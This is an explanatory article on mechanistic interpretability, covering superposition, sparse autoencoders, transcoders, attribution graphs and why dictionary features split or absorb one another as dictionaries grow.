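# How finely sparse features divide a neural network's computation

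## Neurons, features and dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it as it runs. It now mainly studies large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training sets the billions of weights in such a model without attaching a meaning to any of them, so researchers have to choose the pieces in which to describe the computation. A popular choice in recent years has been the sparse dictionary, a set of thousands or millions of learned elements, or *features*, of which perhaps a hundred are active at any one moment. One feature might be active on French text, and another only when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The second is a much smaller piece than the first, and there is some dispute about what determines the size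 of the pieces.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that most later work uses. At each token there is a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in. The stream after layer ℓ is therefore a plain sum:

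h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that the attention and MLP parts of layers 1 to ℓ have added)

where h_0 is the vector for the token itself. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. In its plain form it computes

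MLP(x) = W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2

where x is the vector it reads from the stream, the W's are matrices of weights, the b's are constant offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A common σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The hidden units in the middle of this formula are the layer's neurons. A neuron multiplies x entry by entry with its own row of W_1, sums the products, adds its offset and applies σ; the resulting number is its activation. It then adds its own column of W_2, scaled by that activation, to the stream. So a neuron has a direction along which it reads and a direction along which it writes, and the output of the layer is the sum of what all the neurons write, plus a constant.

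Most recent models use a gated version of the layer, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Here each neuron reads the stream twice, through a "gate" projection and an "up" projection, and multiplies the two results:

g = w_gate · x,  u = w_up · x,  activation = σ(g) × u

A third projection, "down", writes the activation back to the stream. In the variant called SwiGLU, σ is a smooth relative of ReLU, close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. A strongly active neuron therefore computes roughly the product of two readings, and the sign of u determines whether its activation is positive or negative. SwiGLU lowered the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of Shazeer's test model from 1.677 to 1.636 at equal parameter count and computation. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the gain to "divine benevolence". *Is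 SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU.

### Why a neuron rarely means one thing

Neurons seem the obvious units to study because the function σ acts on each one separately, which distinguishes them from all other directions in the layer. The coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, since one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same model.

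Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a typical case from the early layers of the Pythia models. Single neurons there distinguish a particular compound word from other word pairs that share one of its tokens, but also respond to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons isolates one compound almost perfectly. The information that identifies the compound is therefore spread across several neurons, each of which also responds to other things.

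How bad the problem is depends partly on which activations one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, scored the coherence of the texts that activate a neuron. Texts from across the neuron's full range of activations were a mixture, but those that activated it most strongly were about as coherent as the texts for learned features. Coherent top examples are weak evidence, though, because Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random directions produced coherent-looking top examples about as often as real neurons did.

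If neurons are the wrong pieces, directions are the usual replacement. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the concepts present on a given input simply add:

h ≈ α_1 φ_1 + α_2 φ_2 + α_3 φ_3 + …

Each φ is a direction that represents a concept, and each α measures how strongly that concept is present. Projecting h onto a concept's direction gives approximately the concept's strength, and adding more of that direction strengthens the concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of this view, in which all concepts work this way, from a weak version, in which some do. The weak version is well supported, because simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations and adding a single direction can change what a model writes.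 There are counterexamples to the strong version, including quantities that models represent along curves.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are nearly so. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks, reports that polysemantic neurons prompted the idea. Real transformers are also under pressure to share space. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the dimensions available to carry their results by about a hundred to one.

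Shi and colleagues give a small example in which a model has a single number to store two concepts, A and B, each either present (1) or absent (0). The model stores h = A − B. Applying ReLU to h recovers A, and applying ReLU to −h recovers B. This fails only when both concepts are present, because then h is zero and both look absent. If each concept occurs independently on one token in a hundred, the failure occurs on one token in ten thousand, and the readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each concept. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half, however rare the concepts are. Sharing works well here because the concepts are rare, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats rare concepts as the natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

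Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. If two concepts are each represented by a separate neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts. The directions are still at right angles, so there is no superposition. Barez and colleagues therefore class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact, and the tools built on it depend on that hypothesis.

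### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, it should be possible to recover the stock from enough examples. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that attempts this. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model, computes a much longer list of numbers z (the code), and rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec z + c

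Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z_1| + |z_2| + … + |z_n|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Each entry of z belongs to one feature. The feature's row of W_enc and its entry in b determine when it is active, and its column of W_dec is the direction it writes when active. The number of features, n, is the *dictionary width*. Much of the literature also uses "feature" for the concepts that the model represents, which assumes that learned features match those concepts. A learned feature is an estimate of something in the model, and it may be a poor one.

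The penalty is meant to keep the number of active features low. The dictionary's *L0* is this number averaged over tokens. A code of (3, 0, 0, 1) has two active features, whatever their sizes. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in small steps, can't minimize this count directly because the count doesn't change when an activation shifts slightly. The loss therefore uses the *L1* penalty, the sum of the absolute values, which is 4 for the same code. Halving every activation to (1.5, 0, 0, 0.5) halves L1 but leaves L0 unchanged. An autoencoder could therefore lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features, by shrinking its code and lengthening its writing directions to compensate. To prevent this, researchers usually fix those directions at length one, but the penalty still biases activations downwards.

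Later designs set the number of active features directly instead of using a proxy. A Top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest entries of the code on each token and sets the rest to zero. The person training it chooses k, commonly between 32 and 150.

### Ablation, patching and principal components

A plausible label for a feature or neuron doesn't show whether the model uses it. *Ablation* tests this by replacing a component's activation with zero or its average value and measuring how much the output changes. Shi and colleagues report that ablating a neuron that detects French text raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A small effect is ambiguous, though, because another part of the model may compensate by doing the same job.

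*Patching* replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. A researcher might run a model on 36 + 59 and on 32 + 59, copy one layer's activation from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer moves from 95 towards 91. If it does, that layer carries information about the digit that differs.

*Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Researchers often plot activations on the first two or three components to see what shape they form. The method returns no more directions than the space has dimensions, so it cannot by itself separate concepts in superposition. A direction with large variance may also have little effect on the model's output.

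### Who decides the size of the pieces

The analyst chooses the dictionary width before training and sets the sparsity through λ or k. The loss above does not determine how many features a model has. Shi and colleagues mention dictionaries of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. They stress that such figures describe the fitted dictionary and do not count the concepts in the model.

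Researchers also choose the width of a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 300,000 to 30 million features in total. Shabalin and Piotrowski varied the width for a single layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 32,000 to a million features. A wider dictionary tends to break broad features into narrower ones, which makes it hard to tell how much of the fineness was already in the model and how much the tool introduced. If the same features appeared at every width, we could reasonably treat their size as a fact about the model.

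Arithmetic is a useful test case because people already know more than one way to do it. One explanation for how a model completes "36 + 59 =" with 95 is that it handles each pair of last digits separately. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. There are 100 ordered pairs of last digits, or 55 if order doesn't matter, so a modest set of such features could cover the last digit of every sum, and other features could determine the tens.

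The other explanation is a general rule, which works like a dial with ten marks. Turning the dial six places from 0 and then nine more leaves it at 5, and the same turning motion works for every pair of digits. Barez and colleagues lean towards this kind of description for arithmetic. They think operations such as "add 3" or "rotate a vector" capture it more naturally than features tied to particular states.

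Both explanations give 95 for 36 + 59, so the answer can't distinguish them, but they suggest different results under intervention. If the model handles pairs of digits as separate cases, disabling the case for 6 and 9 should disrupt 36 + 59 but not 36 + 58. If it uses a single dial-like mechanism for all pairs, damaging that mechanism should affect many pairs at once.

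## How a transcoder replaces a layer

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains. With one autoencoder before an MLP layer and another after it, a researcher can list the layer's input and output features, but neither autoencoder describes how the layer computes the output features from the input features. We need that step to find out how a model gets from 36 + 59 to 95. Tracing it through the layer's neurons is hard because an autoencoder feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinearity.

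The difficulty arises even in a single neuron, because one feature's effect can depend on what else is in the text. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q measure how strongly two features are present. If p is 0.5 and q is 0, the neuron outputs 0, and a small increase in p changes nothing. If q is 1 instead, the neuron outputs 0.5, and any increase in p raises the output by the same amount. An output feature may depend on thousands of neurons like this one.

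Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the consequence with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one input might show that this feature activates another feature after the MLP, but not whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active without the later one. Averaging over many inputs estimates the connection's overall effect, but hides how much it mattered on any particular input.

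### Predicting the output from the input

Their remedy is the *transcoder*, an idea that two earlier groups had proposed without exploring it. Given the MLP's input, it learns to predict the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ (|z_1| + |z_2| + … + |z_n|)

Here x is the MLP's input vector. A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict what the MLP would add to the residual stream, so it can replace the MLP in the running model. Its formula is also that of a plain MLP, with many more hidden units and only a few of them active at once.

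Call a feature's row of W_enc its encoder vector e, and its column of W_dec its decoder vector d. Consider a feature in an early layer with activation z. It adds z d to the residual stream. Since the stream is a sum, z d is still one of the terms when a later layer reads it. A feature in that later layer, with encoder e′ and offset b′, computes the following before its ReLU:

e′ · (h_0 + … + z d + …) + b′

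The earlier feature's share of this number is

z (d · e′)

The dot product d · e′ is fixed by the transcoders' weights, so only z depends on the text. For example, if the stream has three dimensions, with d = (2, 0, 1) and e′ = (0.5, 3, −0.2), the dot product is 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the connection between the two features has this strength on every text. The earlier feature contributes 4 to the later one on a text where its activation is 5, and 0.4 on a text where its activation is 0.5. If b′ is −3 and nothing else contributes, the later feature is active on the first text and inactive on the second.

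This covers the direct route along the stream at a single token. An attention head can also carry the earlier feature's output to another token, which adds two factors: the weight the head gives to the earlier token, which depends on the text, and the fixed matrix the head applies to whatever it moves. Shi and colleagues point out that the derivation treats attention patterns as constants, so it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Layers also rescale the stream before reading it, and this scale is usually also held constant at its value for the given input.

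Taking the same dot product between e′ and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary ranks the tokens by how strongly each would activate the feature directly. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top five were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*. Dunefsky and colleagues then tried to work out what features do without looking at any text that activates them. They traced one layer-8 feature back to an opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

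The fixed part of a connection is less informative by itself than the example suggests. Millions of features share one stream, so many pairs have a large dot product by accident and never occur together. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of the positive connections beyond the 99.9999th percentile in strength linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. They got more interpretable lists of connections by weighting each one by how often and how strongly its two features are active together, but this method relies heavily on those statistics.

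### Transcoders against autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small (120 million parameters) and two Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion). To measure fidelity, they replaced one MLP layer with its transcoder and recorded how much the model's prediction loss rose. At equal L0, the transcoders matched or beat autoencoders trained on the MLP's output, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. They also read the top examples for 50 random features of each kind, without knowing which kind they were reading. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, a difference too small to favor either method.

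A test on a known circuit was more informative. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small continues with a later year, and one MLP layer near the end of the model is responsible for much of this behavior. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the transcoder features, or the layer's neurons, whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts. Recovering most of the model's performance took only a handful of features but many more neurons. Performance fell sharply when they added the 24th feature, which promotes all years about equally, and even the full transcoder performed worse than the original layer. Each of the most important features was active on years in a certain range and promoted the years after that range, so the transcoder represented the comparison of two years as a set of overlapping ranges.

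The case for transcoders as the more interpretable dictionary rests mainly on Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They had one language model write an explanation of each feature and then tested the explanation. In the "fuzzing" test, a model uses the explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text are ones that activate the feature. They also introduced the *skip transcoder*, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

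TC(x) = W_dec z + W_skip x + b

The extra path exists because a plain transcoder with 32 active features can respond to a small change in its input along at most 32 writing directions, while an MLP layer typically responds along far more. The matrix W_skip covers the roughly linear part of the layer's behavior, leaving the rest to the features.

| Model | Active features | Fuzzing: autoencoder | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Loss increase: autoencoder | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip transcoder |
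|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Paulo and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly beat the autoencoder on explanations. On Pythia 160M, the plain transcoder had lower fidelity than the autoencoder, unlike in the earlier study, and only the skip transcoder had higher fidelity. But the skip path adds W_skip, a dense matrix that no one has broken into interpretable parts. A later proposal, sparse mixtures of linear transforms, uses linear maps themselves as the units.

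### Features that write to many layers

Ordinary transcoders work one layer at a time, but models often spread a computation across several layers. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so older information fades unless later layers write it again at a larger size. Separate transcoders for each layer then learn much the same feature several times. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features.

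A *cross-layer transcoder* lets one feature do this repeated writing. The feature has a single encoder, which reads the stream at its own layer, and a separate decoder for that layer and for each one after it. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ adds up contributions from all features so far:

ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) z_1 + W_(2→ℓ) z_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) z_ℓ

Here z_1 is the code at layer 1, and W_(1→ℓ) holds the decoders with which layer-1 features write to layer ℓ. Because each prediction depends on the features of every earlier layer, all layers have to train together, on a joint loss:

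loss = Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ z_i)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features, and d_i is all the decoders of feature i joined end to end. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty comes closer to counting active features than the L1 penalty does. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The connection formula is nearly the same, but it replaces the single d with the sum of the earlier feature's decoders that write before the later feature reads.

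On an analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the cross-layer replacement has a different causal structure from the model, which raises doubts about its faithfulness.

Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute, since the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 processor. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer versions only for the two smallest. Because of the compute required, researchers still use per-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges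 with Scale* (2026), for instance, finds circuits in Qwen-3 models with a separate transcoder of 163,840 features for each layer.

### The replacement model

Once every MLP layer has a substitute, the whole model can run on transcoder features with attention unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *replacement model*. To avoid trivial cases, they tested it on tokens that the original 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest dictionary, of 10 million features, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of these tokens. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for GPT-2 small, using 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 are active per token.

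These figures look poor compared with loss increases of around 1%, partly because errors accumulate across layers. Each layer's encoder was trained only on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model all the earlier approximations have altered its input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three tests: replacing a single layer, replacing all layers but giving each one clean input, and replacing all layers and letting the errors propagate. A replacement that exactly reproduced each MLP would score about the same on all three. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an image model, where replacing late layers left performance near the baseline but replacing every layer for all tokens reduced it. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders performed similarly in that comparison.

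A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They run the original model and record the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoders' prediction at every layer and token. They add this difference back as a constant, the *error term*, and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the original output on that prompt. It would do so even with a very bad dictionary, because the error terms would supply nearly all of the MLP output. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the dictionary is good, let alone that the original model works by the same steps.

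### Attribution graphs

With attention and rescaling frozen, the only remaining nonlinearities are in the features, and the computation can be drawn as a network called an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another. Between two features, this is z (d · e′) plus any contribution through attention heads. A feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold, so they account for its activity completely. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph does not explain the errors.

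In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, their model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the matching first letters, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG". The word "Digital" activates three features, which respond to it in different cases and contexts. All three connect to the same later features, so the researchers merged them by hand into one "supernode".

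Unpruned graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. The pruning procedure first takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges coming into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the influence of each node on every other along paths of all lengths. The procedure keeps the most influential nodes, enough to account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and leaves about one edge in 500. On another acronym prompt, a loose threshold kept 236 nodes and the default kept 55.

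Influence can also be used to measure how much a graph explains. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error term. Suppose three quarters of the influence on the output comes from one feature and a quarter from an error term, and the feature gets half its input from the prompt and half from another error term. The replacement score is then 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The *completeness score* is more lenient. It is the average fraction of each node's direct input that comes from something other than error terms, with influential nodes given more weight.

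For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones, while completeness was almost equal at 0.80 and 0.78. A joint replication published in 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations confirmed the advantage of cross-layer transcoders even at equal parameter counts, though the gap was not dramatic. In the same publication, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe graphs that were generally sensible but had missing pieces. Skip paths lowered the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders without raising their replacement score on GPT-2, perhaps because the skip paths pass on errors from earlier layers. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of transcoders to match the model's final output. The replacement imitated the output better, with KL divergence (a distance between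 two sets of predictions) falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but its features explained less of the path to that output, and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

Open releases in 2026 have brought cross-layer transcoders to larger models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training them, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the weights of a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. It has 32,768 features per layer, with 360 active on each token across the whole model. Its replacement score is 0.617 and its completeness is 0.902. The two studies used different prompts, and Zhuo and colleagues left out easy ones, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that their transcoder is worse.

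The dictionary for Qwen3-8B-Base leaves 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. With a fixed budget of 10 active features per layer, unexplained variance was highest in the middle layers, exceeding 40% in layers 15 to 19, and was under 4% in the last layer. Sharing one budget of 360 across all layers moved features towards the middle and raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the dictionary width lowers the unexplained variance by about 11%. At that rate, halving it would take roughly 76 times as many features, but this estimate is rough because they tested only a fourfold range of widths.

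Replacement scores also need a baseline. A graph built from all of a model's own neurons scores 1.0 because it has no error terms, but it is far too dense to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore compared transcoders with neurons, limiting the neurons to the same number of active units, on 30 prompts from Gemma 3 models. The Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons when 10 to 100 units were active per token, but another set of transcoders, trained with Top-k, did not.

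Some computations remain hidden even when the scores are high. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows features for the earlier "Sally" promoting this answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. When the model was given a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why it refused.

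Each graph also describes only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare graphs to "execution traces", records of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but finding out how it adds numbers in general requires comparing graphs for many sums.

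## Why features split as dictionaries grow

In the attribution graph for the "National Digital Analytics Group" prompt, three separate features responded to the word "Digital". A smaller dictionary might have had a single feature there. The finer division could reflect concepts in the model, but the training loss may also favor narrow features whatever concepts the model contains.

### Four ways to miss a concept

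*Feature splitting* occurs when several narrower features replace one broad feature. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for features that track the first letter of a word in Google's Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, the letter L had two features, one active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on words starting with a capital. To detect such splits automatically, they trained a classifier on the most useful feature and then on the best two. They counted a split if the second feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.) This kind of splitting does little harm because the two features together still cover the concept.

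*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Another of the Gemma dictionaries has a feature that seems to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". A feature for the various forms of "short" activates instead. The component of its writing direction along "starts with S" is about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but its activation is about five times as high, so it contributes roughly as much along that direction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature on this word, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, the ablation had no significant effect. The main feature's strongest examples don't reveal that it misses this word. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested. Shi and colleagues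 put the highest average rates at about 35% of the words that a linear classifier gets right, but note that this figure depends on three thresholds set by hand.

*Composition* joins independent concepts in one feature, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use the example of three colors and three shapes. Six features can describe every colored shape, with two active at a time. If the dictionary has room for nine features, it can have one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. This makes it sparser without describing anything new. Their best-known example from a real model is a feature for Albert Einstein in GPT-2 small. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the writing directions of the first one's features, and it split the Einstein feature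 into directions for scientists, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E, among others.

A feature that activates when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 also combines two conditions. Twenty features, ten for each number, could represent the last digits of any two numbers being added with two features active at a time, while a hundred pair features could do it with only one active. The sparsity penalty favors fewer active features, but it may not be why the pair features exist, because the last digit of a sum depends on both digits together.

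A dictionary with too few features has the opposite problem, called *hedging*, in which correlated concepts merge into one feature. *Feature Hedging* (2025) traces this to the reconstruction term of the loss. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes what looks like a case in Google's gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. A single feature in a dictionary of 4,096 was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* film franchise, while a dictionary of 131,072 had separate features for these subjects.

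### What the loss rewards

Suppose 30% of the inputs about animals are about dogs. With separate features for "animal" and "dog", one feature is active on 70% of these inputs and two on the other 30%, so the average L0 is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. If the dog feature's output instead includes "animal" as well as "dog", and the animal feature is inactive on dogs, exactly one feature is active on every animal input and the average L0 falls to 1.0. The reconstruction is the same, but the "animal" feature now means "animal other than a dog".

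Chanin and colleagues prove that a dictionary can slide from one arrangement to the other. Let a and d be perpendicular directions of length one for "animal" and "dog", and let δ be any number from 0 to 1:

animal feature: reads along a − δd, writes a

dog feature: reads along d, writes d + δa

On a cat, the input is a. The animal feature has activation 1, the dog feature has activation 0, and the output is a. On a dog, the input is a + d, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the output is

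(1 − δ)a + (d + δa) = a + d

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ. The L1 penalty, averaged over the animal inputs, is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (2 − δ) = 1.3 − 0.3δ

Every small step towards δ = 1 lowers it, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. The L0 stays at 1.3 until δ reaches 1, where it drops to 1.0.

In this proof, the dog feature's writing direction grows to a length of √2. Training usually fixes the length at one. The dog feature then needs an activation of √2 to write the same amount, and the penalty at full absorption is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.41, or about 1.12, which is still well below 1.3.

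Shi and colleagues point out that the proof only compares members of one family of dictionaries, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Experiments with artificial data suggest that trained dictionaries do absorb. Chanin and colleagues placed four perpendicular concepts in a space of 50 dimensions and trained a dictionary with four features. It recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but it absorbed when one occurred only alongside another. When they let the narrower concept occur alone 5% of the time, absorption became partial, and the broad feature's activation was 1.00 when its concept was alone and 0.67 when both were present. There is no superposition with four perpendicular concepts in 50 dimensions, so absorption doesn't depend on it.

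If a dictionary has room for only one feature, training it on the dog and animal data produces hedging. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a feature that writes only "animal" misses the dog component on 30% of the inputs, for a mean squared error of 0.30. Turning its direction about 20 degrees towards "dog" lowers the error to about 0.19, but the feature then also writes a little "dog" for every cat. *Feature Hedging* reports the same pattern for a broad and a narrow concept that share one feature. The loss has a single minimum, which lies between the direction of the broad concept and the sum of the two concepts' directions.

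A dictionary may even split something that has no parts. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data that formed two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two features. Since the data contained only two clusters, the finer division came entirely from the loss.

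### A condition on optimal dictionaries

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that accounts for splitting and absorption together. It holds for any dictionary that minimizes squared error plus an L1 penalty, with activations of zero or more and writing directions of length one, and it assumes nothing about how the data arose. To state it, rescale the activation z of each feature by its mean m:

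s = (z − m) / m

A feature's rescaled activation s is −1 when the feature is inactive and above 0 when it is more active than average. The cosine c between two features' writing directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In an optimal dictionary, −c must lie between the lowest and highest values of s for one feature on the inputs where the other is inactive. With more than two features, the list of all the −c values must lie inside the convex hull of the corresponding lists of s, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all.

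If a dictionary has separate animal and dog features, the dog feature is inactive whenever the animal feature is. Its s is therefore always −1 on those inputs, and the condition holds only if c is 1. The two features would then write in the same direction and amount to a single feature. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a broad feature and a narrower one that is active only when the broad one is.

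Two sparse, independent concepts pass the test because each takes its full range of values while the other is absent. "Dog" and "animal other than a dog" also pass, since each is active on some inputs where the other isn't. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into features that exclude one another, and Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that the model itself lacks hierarchies.

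The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it describes the ideal minimum, which a trained autoencoder may not reach. Still, Dorrell found no violations among about 14 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 small dictionary on the kind of web text used to train it, but did find them on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For instance, a feature that usually marks French loan words in English was active on so much of the French text that it was active everywhere a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" was. Whether two features form a hierarchy therefore depends on the text as well as the dictionary.

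By the same theory, the L1 objective doesn't make splitting stop at the model's own concepts. If two features with perpendicular directions are each active at strength 1, the penalty is 2. A single feature pointing along their sum needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. With unlimited width, the loss can keep falling until each input has one active feature, shared only with inputs that lie in the same direction from the dictionary's constant offset. A representation that follows a curve has infinitely many such directions. Splitting stops earlier only when the remaining errors are so small relative to the penalty that another feature wouldn't lower the total loss.

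### Do different dictionaries agree?

Leask and colleagues call units *canonical* if they are unique, complete and indivisible, and report that sparse autoencoders do not find such units.

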